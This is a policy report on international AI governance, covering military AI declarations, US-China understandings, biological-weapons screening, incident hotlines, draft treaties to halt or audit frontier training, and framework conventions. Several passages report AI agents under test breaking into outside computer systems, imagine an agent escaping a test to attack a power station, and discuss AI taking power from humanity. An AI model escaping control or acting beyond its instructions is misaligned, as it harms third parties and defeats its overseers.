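The consensus rule probably does not explain the whole deadlock, judging by a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. These summits produce declarations that any country may sign or ignore, so no government can block one.

More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more specific document in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

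The 2026 declaration contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they support clear chains of command, testing and training. They also agree to share information about how they supervise military AI, where national security allows. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had complained before the summit that unenforceable guidelines would not be enough.

So the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign principles that carried no legal risk. Politics may have played a part, since the American government changed between the second and third summits. But neither country needed a veto to avoid making a commitment, and moving the autonomous weapons talks to another forum would not by itself change their minds.

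### Human control of military decisions

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) describes this as a first for the two countries and reports that the Chinese government's summary made the same point.

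It was a joint position, not a treaty, and it included no inspections or definitions. It was also unclear whether further talks would follow. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States, and a brief round of official discussions had stalled. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

The promise was easy to make because neither government had an obvious reason to let software launch nuclear weapons. It also did not cover how a leader decides whether to use them. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would base it on the system's mistake. An agreement to prevent that would have to cover early-warning systems, which both countries keep secret.

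Xi and President Trump appear to have gone further in November 2026. After they met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

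VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Without a text, nobody outside the two governments can tell what counts as a major operation, or whether "involved" means approving a plan or only watching a screen.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must be left to humans. Otherwise, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which makes the limits harder to define.

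In an interview on 20 November, the day the Geneva conference was due to finish, Bessent described an American promise to keep humans involved. American diplomats were meanwhile resisting a binding treaty with a similar aim. The two positions are compatible, because the understanding with Xi would apparently permit some attacks that the treaty campaigners want might forbid. For example, if a general orders 500 autonomous drones to attack an enemy division, a human has launched the operation, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

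The understanding did not depend on a general improvement in relations. On 16 November, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that competition over AI would continue and would not affect the agreement. This supports one argument for a separate agreement on each danger, which is that rivals can settle one question while they still dispute others.

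### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention applies whether or not AI helped to make a weapon, because it covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A government that used an AI model to design a toxin for an attack would break the convention, just as it would if its scientists had found the toxin in a plant.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, parties may not help any state, group or person acquire such weapons, and each must prohibit and prevent their development on its own territory. The convention does not specify how these duties apply to a company that releases an AI model. A model is not a germ or a toxin, and a general-purpose chatbot is not equipment designed for hostile use. A government could argue that its duty to prevent such weapons requires it to regulate dangerous models, but the convention sets out no tests or safeguards for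 them.

A supplementary agreement could fill that gap, for example by requiring developers to test whether their models give dangerous help. States have not negotiated one, and their talks in Geneva have concentrated on an older weakness, the lack of any way to verify compliance.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including by looking again at verification. In December 2024 the group came close to recommending two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries use biology peacefully, but it did not reach consensus. It also missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, as the autonomous weapons talks do, and it has struggled to agree even though almost no government openly defends biological weapons.

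In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave few details, but this was a notable change, because the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention in 2001.

AI could help to search scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and the reports that parties send each year. It might notice that a laboratory had bought far more equipment than its published research required. But violations are rare, and a search for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories worth watching and five of them are making weapons. A program that catches all five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others would produce this list:

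5 real violations + 0.01 × 9,995 false alarms ≈ 105 laboratories

Only about one flagged laboratory in 21 would be guilty. A better program would flag fewer laboratories, but someone would still have to visit each one it flagged, and the convention has no inspectors. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the program and chose its data.

Another proposal is for companies that make DNA to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many large companies already do this voluntarily. No treaty requires it, and if one company refuses a buyer, the buyer could try a less careful one.

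National rules are uneven. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace it. AI also makes screening harder. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues found that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on improvements that caught most of these proteins.

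Governments would give up nothing of military value by joining a treaty on screening. If they can't agree on one, the reason will have to be something like cost, distrust or lack of attention, rather than a wish to keep a weapon.

### Cyberattacks and AI incidents

No treaty limits AI-assisted cyberattacks by one government on another. Conventions on cybercrime deal with criminals, not government hackers. UN members have endorsed voluntary rules, including one against damaging the systems that essential services depend on, but states still accuse each other of breaking these rules.

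The newest agreement, between the United States and China, covers how the two countries communicate after an AI incident. On 25 September 2026, following an earlier summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

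The two governments appear to have followed this up. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent has met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, to create a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of AI-related threats. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, attributed the launch of a new dialogue to Bessent in a report on 11 November. Neither report describes one government warning the other.

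Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test in California and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power station. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them. If Washington calls within an hour, explains what happened and shares what it knows about the agent, Beijing has less reason to retaliate.

The call would help only if Chinese officials believed the caller. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could also claim that an AI system had escaped. The caller would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's records, which might reveal how the company's systems work. A government may also hesitate to admit an accident that would embarrass one of its leading companies.

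One precedent is the convention on nuclear accidents that states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires governments to give early warning of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. If a government stays silent, radiation detectors in neighbouring countries can still reveal the accident. An AI incident may leave no such trace until it causes damage, so a US-China channel would depend more on each side's willingness to report incidents.

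A hotline would also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had military hotlines.

Competition could also limit what the two governments tell each other. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their technical lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. A government that sees the other's models this way may share a warning about a runaway system, but it is less likely to describe a weakness that the other could exploit.

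### Why some agreements came quickly

The US-China understandings took far less time than the autonomous weapons talks, which have lasted more than twelve years. Having two participants instead of 128 surely helped, but the subjects were also easier because neither country had to give up a weapon, admit inspectors or accept a definition. Both countries declined to sign the 2026 military AI declaration, so their understandings with each other do not show a general willingness to limit military AI.

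The two countries had made a similar promise in September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of business secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer networks, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The two countries had no agreed way to check compliance, so neither could prove its case to the other.

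Unverified promises can still be useful when both sides want to keep them. An American or Chinese officer who opposes giving software control of nuclear weapons can now point to a statement by their own president. But the promise is weakest when one side would gain from breaking it, for instance if its army came to believe that a fully automated force would win a war.

The autonomous weapons talks count against the claim that governments will sign a treaty if its subject is narrow enough. The talks concern one class of weapon, in a forum built for such agreements, and experts have already drafted the elements of a text. The talks have stalled because some powerful countries expect the weapons to be useful and do not want binding limits on them. A narrower treaty, such as one banning only autonomous weapons that target people, might have a better chance, but it would have to leave out most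 of the weapons those countries want.

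## The case for one broad agreement on AI

Separate treaties suit dangers that arise separately. A treaty on hijacking can ignore letter bombs, because a hijacker needs different tools from a bomber. With AI, the same model might help both a hacker and someone making a pathogen. Supporters of a broad agreement therefore want rules on the technology itself. They make four claims:

1. One model can carry many dangers at once, so rules on each use come too late.
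2. Nobody can list all the dangers in advance.
3. Loss of control is not a use that anyone chooses, so a weapons treaty does not apply to it.
4. All the most capable models need advanced chips and large training runs, which governments can control more easily than countless separate uses.

Even if all four are true, they support rules only for the most capable models. They give no reason to regulate a spam filter.

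### Why rules on uses may come too late

Suppose testers working under a pathogen treaty find that a new chatbot gives dangerous help. The developer can train it to refuse, but the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who steals a copy can try to undo that training. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to act before a model is trained. Once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures.

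A narrow treaty could also require tests during training. But under five such treaties, five teams of inspectors might visit the same data centre to examine the same model, each with different powers to stop the work. A broad agreement could have a single inspectorate, which would be simpler.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and accepts that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm, or every ability that would make the harm possible. Tests for known dangers are also unreliable, because rewording the questions can change a model's score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

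Test results are also hard to interpret. The researcher Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do it with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe.

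Shifting the burden of proof to developers does not fully solve the problem, because a developer cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. This is one reason most proposals start from training compute, a cruder measure but one that does not depend on a list of dangers.

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and other laboratories got into outside computer systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). These incidents illustrate the claim about loss of control. A ban on hostile uses would not clearly cover them, because no government or company had chosen to attack.

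In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a news digest from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

Scher and colleagues think that if AI became far more capable than people, it could permanently take power from humanity and probably cause its extinction. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe.

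The claim about chips is the most practical of the four. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, governments can deny access to it, and inspectors can count it. But controlling chips helps only while dangerous models need many of them, so some proposals also restrict research.

### Scher and colleagues: a halt led by two countries

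In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about loss of control, published a full draft agreement. It would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove a motive, which a purpose test might require.

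| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report first; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, unless the activity has a special exemption |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
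| Keeping computing power above that of 16 H100 chips in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

A developer seeking approval would have to disclose all its training code and data, and estimate how much computing power it needed. It could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

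Sixteen H100 chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The limit also makes secret training very slow. If the chips ran at half their maximum speed, a banned run would take:

10^24 operations ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5 operations per second) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

The same chips could reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks. An owner would have to report such a run, but inspectors might not notice an unreported one.

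The chip limit would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To provide the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

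Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the required computing by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they expect the ban to affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

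This is probably the hardest part of the draft to apply. A mathematician who finds a faster way to solve large equations may not know that it also speeds up AI training. Officials could publish a list of forbidden subjects, but anyone trying to cheat might use the list to decide what to research.

An Executive Council would hold authority, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new policy. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits for 30 days, but either country could veto the change. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could admit more members.

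An agreement with two members avoids the problem that slowed the autonomous weapons talks, where any of 128 countries could block a decision. But either member could still block a tighter limit.

Although the draft is a single text, Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would probably cover different parts of it. They give nuclear weapons as an example. One treaty created the IAEA, another limited the spread of the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union separately negotiated cuts to their own arsenals. So even this very broad proposal is mainly a case for one set of aims, and its rules could be divided among several documents.

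### Scholefield and colleagues: a pause that depends on an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which training a model above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's information security and the way the company is run. Development could continue unless the auditors found the risk unacceptable, in which case an international network of AI safety institutes could pause it.

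The treaty would therefore not ban crossing the threshold, so it would sacrifice less than a general halt if AI turns out to be safer than its critics fear. The security audit is useful because a model that is safe in its developer's hands may be dangerous if stolen.

The threshold matters less here than it would in a ban, but it still determines which models get checked. Proposals in the review set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some set more than one threshold. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a joint international laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25.

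A conditional treaty depends heavily on the auditors' judgement. If a company has spent billions of dollars on a model and the tests are ambiguous, its government may press the national institute to approve it. Scher and colleagues object to waiting for dangerous abilities to appear, because nobody can reliably predict when they will. Their draft would stop large training runs without requiring evidence about the particular model, while Scholefield and colleagues would pause a project because of what an audit found. Which approach governments choose depends largely on how much they trust the tests.

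### The Council of Europe convention

One broad treaty on AI has already been written. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties agree to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement and almost any subject, from unfair treatment of job applicants to false information in an election.

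But the convention exempts much of what an arms control negotiator would care about. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Private companies build most advanced AI, but the convention applies directly only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" (European Commission, 2025). Norway has chosen to apply the principles, the European Union will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The same company could therefore face different duties under the convention in different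 countries.

This makes the law hard to predict, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), and the problem is more serious because private companies have such a large role in AI. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles and duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about enforcement. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, is more positive about the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles, but also expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

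The convention is not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China or Russia. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May according to the Council of Europe (2026). According to LexBlog, the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications would have to come from member states. Even if four suitable countries had ratified in December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until April 2027.

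Signing alone may have given governments much of what they wanted. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports international law scholar Mujib Jimoh's theory that the convention is "expressive hard law", a binding treaty in form that for now mainly lets governments express support for human rights in AI. Signatories must not defeat its purpose in the meantime, but they can put off detailed changes to their own laws.

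### Three designs, three systems

The three AI systems used earlier to compare treaty clauses show how much these designs differ.

| | Chatbot, 3 × 10^25 operations | Protein-design model, 2 × 10^23 operations | Drone targeting system, much less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No new model of this size; existing ones could stay in use | Needs approval, which may be easier for medical work | Probably too small for the training limits |
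| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits and a possible pause | Depends on the threshold | Probably too small |
| Council of Europe convention | Each party chooses how to regulate the company | Each party chooses how to regulate the company | Excluded as national defence |

None of the three broad agreements would do much about the targeting system, so governments that adopted one would still need a separate treaty to limit autonomous weapons. Scholefield and colleagues also leave out unemployment, inequality and environmental damage, because the proposals they review do not directly apply to those problems.

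### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The idea of controlling a technology at its source is older than the nuclear treaties. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and expected other countries to build their own. A committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the State Department a plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report argued that inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, because inspectors would have to guess what each government intended, and a government could seize its own plants whenever it wanted a bomb.

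The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. If inspectors found a national enrichment plant, they would not need to ask what it was for, because no country could lawfully have one. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats unauthorised training runs in much the same way.

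Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then arrange controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement, which it never got. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

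The two sides mainly disagreed over who should give up an advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check other countries for secret ones. The Soviet Union also expected to lose votes in a body where most members sided with the United States. Stalin already wanted a bomb, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

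No country ever tested the proposed authority, so the proposal's failure is little evidence about whether the authority would have worked. It does show that a country that is behind may reject a sound method of control. AI differs in that no country has a monopoly on advanced models. The United States and China could stop at the same time, and Scher and colleagues would give each a veto. But they acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, while China might worry that a halt would leave it permanently second.

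After the plan failed, governments settled for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left nuclear plants in national hands and relied on inspections. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement on AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Parliament cannot make governments negotiate such a treaty.

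### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that a broad agreement could delay useful discoveries along with dangerous ones. Their draft would allow existing models to stay in use and make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But it would be hard to write an exception for a general model that helps with medicine, engineering and teaching, and that breadth is part of what makes AI valuable.

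Their main reply is that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. A rough calculation shows how much depends on that number. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, and a halt delayed this by 20 years:

60 million × 0.01 × 20 = 12 million deaths that AI could have prevented

With a world population of about 8 billion, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A halt that removed the whole risk would then save many times more lives than it lost. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, expected deaths would fall to 8 million, and the halt would lose more lives than it saved. Lives saved and lost would be equal at 0.15 per cent, or 12 million expected deaths.

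These figures leave out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for a halt, and every benefit of AI other than fewer deaths, which would weaken it. A halt might also reduce the risk without removing it. Still, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can reasonably reject the draft while accepting all its technical arguments.

Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that the agreement would give governments too much power to monitor researchers and computers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is coming and that someone could control it. A reader who doubts either assumption may be more worried about the monitoring.

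### Vague promises and determined cheats

A broad agreement on AI can be precise, although critics often say that covering everything leads to promises that mean very little. The Council of Europe convention supports their criticism, since its parties must respect human dignity but may decide for themselves what that requires of a company. The draft by Scher and colleagues, however, applies to every use of a large model and states exactly what it bans. It does this by counting calculations, which are only a rough guide to danger, so a broad agreement may be precise about something that matters less than the harm itself.

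Cheating is a more serious problem, because the broader an agreement is, the more a government can gain by breaking it. Breaking a treaty on blinding lasers gains a government one weapon, while secretly developing AI after others have stopped could bring it better cyberattacks, faster weapons research and a stronger economy, all from the same project.

A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft leaves existing chips in monitored data centres so that people can keep using today's AI. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100 chips and ran the chips at half speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the draft's limit, in about 23 days. Other countries would know at once but would have little time to respond.

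Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone else would lose the use of current AI. They chose instead to keep the chips and rely on detection, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. They admit that leaders who suspected a secret rival might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

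The risk of cheating is a stronger objection to a total halt than to a conditional treaty. Under the plan by Scholefield and colleagues, honest developers could keep working unless an audit found an unacceptable risk, so a developer that cheated would have less chance to overtake them. But if auditors paused the leading projects, any hidden project would gain the same advantage as under a total halt.

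### Calls to slow down

Some people who build AI now want to slow it down. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. According to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

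These calls make an agreement look less remote, but they are for pacing AI development rather than stopping it, and the firm commitments concern evaluators, who do not slow development by themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so companies have a reason to want common rules, although the leading ones may also benefit if the rules keep newcomers from catching up.

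### American opposition

The American government openly opposes a broad agreement. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

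The United States had already taken this position in February. At a summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that bureaucracy and central control would stand in the way of AI's benefits, according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026). The United States did sign the Council of Europe convention in 2024, but under President Biden.

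Supporters of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could reply that it would not put a world body in charge of American companies. The United States would hold half the seats on the council and could veto its decisions. The agreement would also slow China, which addresses part of Trump's concern about the race. But Trump also objected to anything that would "control and stifle" AI, and a ban on large training runs would do that.

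China's position is less clear. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026). That principle is compatible with either a strict treaty or no treaty.

The midterm elections of November 2026 may change US domestic policy sooner than the US position on treaties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the president decides whether to negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote. With 56 of 100 seats, Democrats would need 11 more votes if every senator took part.

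### Talks without limits

The Trump administration accepts some cooperation. It has agreed to exchange warnings with China about AI-related threats, and it says the two countries want humans involved in military decisions. Such talks can begin quickly, need no inspectors and leave each country free to develop its technology. They may be more sensible than a limit for a government that considers the dangers real but too uncertain to justify one.

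A warning system helps most after something has gone wrong. It would not stop a developer from training a model that might escape its control, or give the other country a right to object before training began. If loss of control were irreversible, learning about it quickly might not be enough.

Even so, talks could be a first step towards limits. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for their full agreement. They describe a version that starts with openness and measures to build trust, then adds restrictions as support grows. The Trump administration could take part in the early steps without accepting the later ones.

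## Umbrella treaties, revision and exit

Governments that cannot yet agree on limits may still agree on how to negotiate them, using a treaty called a framework convention. Its parties commit to a broad aim and regular meetings, and leave detailed duties to later protocols. An AI framework convention could cover the whole technology and still deal with dangers one at a time through protocols.

The drafters of an umbrella treaty would have to decide how its duties can change as AI changes, and how any limits end. Researchers have discussed how limits should end much less than how strict they should be.

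### From aims to duties

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, find three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. Some state the convention's purpose. Others set general duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, which bind the parties even though nobody has yet spelled them out. The rest create a conference of the parties, which meets regularly, and a secretariat for administration.

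Work on specific duties then usually goes like this:

1. The conference reviews the problem and opens talks on a protocol.
2. The parties adopt a protocol with specific duties.
3. Each state decides whether to ratify it.
4. The conference checks how the protocol is working, and revises it or starts on another.

Most protocols are open only to states that have already joined the convention. But a state can usually join the convention and stay out of a protocol it dislikes, so a long list of members may not mean that many of them have accepted real limits.

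Drafters can also put some firm duties in the convention itself. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, has detailed rules on shipping waste between countries, but its negotiators left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol.

### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. By the early 1980s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, but the evidence was incomplete. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention to protect the ozone layer, on 22 March 1985 (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). Its parties agreed to do research and cooperate but set no limit on CFCs.

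The limits came two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. *Article 2*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the original schedule. Each party first had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

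Halving CFCs turned out not to be enough. The protocol's drafters had allowed for this with a procedure called adjustment, which lets the parties tighten the limits on any substance already listed. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting where the parties try to reach consensus on it. If they fail, they can vote. Six months after the official notice, the new limit normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

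At first, a proposal needed votes from two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users more influence. Under the current version, also published by UNEP, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries that have later deadlines and a majority of the other parties. If 110 of those developing countries and 40 others voted, a proposal would need 100 votes, with at least 56 from the first group and 21 from the second. The developing countries could not by themselves impose a limit on the others, and no single country could block one.

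UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties agreed on the earliest of these in London on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

The parties can also use the procedure to loosen a rule. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records new exceptions for servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. The parties agreed to these in November 2018, and the exceptions took effect in June 2019.

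Adding a new substance takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties amended the treaty to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. They adopted the amendment in Kigali on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

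The results have been good. An official United Nations handbook (2018) reports that the ozone layer is healing and should recover by about mid-century.

An AI protocol could borrow the adjustment procedure for its compute threshold, which the parties would list in the protocol and change by a vote. A rule on something the protocol did not yet mention, such as how much computing a finished model may use, would need an amendment.

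But AI would strain even the faster procedure. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The London adjustment took about eight months from agreement to effect, and the Kigali Amendment took about 26. Over those periods, the computing needed would fall by these factors:

3^(8/12) ≈ 2 for the adjustment, and 3^(26/12) ≈ 11 for the amendment

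A threshold that was right on the day of the vote would be twice as high as it should be when it took effect by the fast route, and eleven times as high by the slow one. Negotiators could avoid some of this by writing a series of reductions into the original text, as they did for CFCs in 1987.

### The convention on conventional weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has the same basic structure, with limits on weapons set out in protocols, but it has achieved much less. UNODA explains that any party may propose a protocol on another kind of weapon at any time. The table combines UNODA's figures with adoption dates from Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* and the UN's treaty register.

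| Protocol | Adopted | What it restricts | Parties in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 October 1980 | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 119 |
| II | 10 October 1980, amended 3 May 1996 | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 106 (amended version) |
| III | 10 October 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 115 |
| IV | 13 October 1995 | Blinding lasers | 109 |
| V | 28 November 2003 | Explosives left behind after a war | 97 |

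Negotiators wrote the first three protocols together with the convention. In the 46 years since, its parties have added only two more, and none after 2003. In November 2026 they decided to keep working on autonomous weapons, but that decision did not commit them to a sixth protocol.

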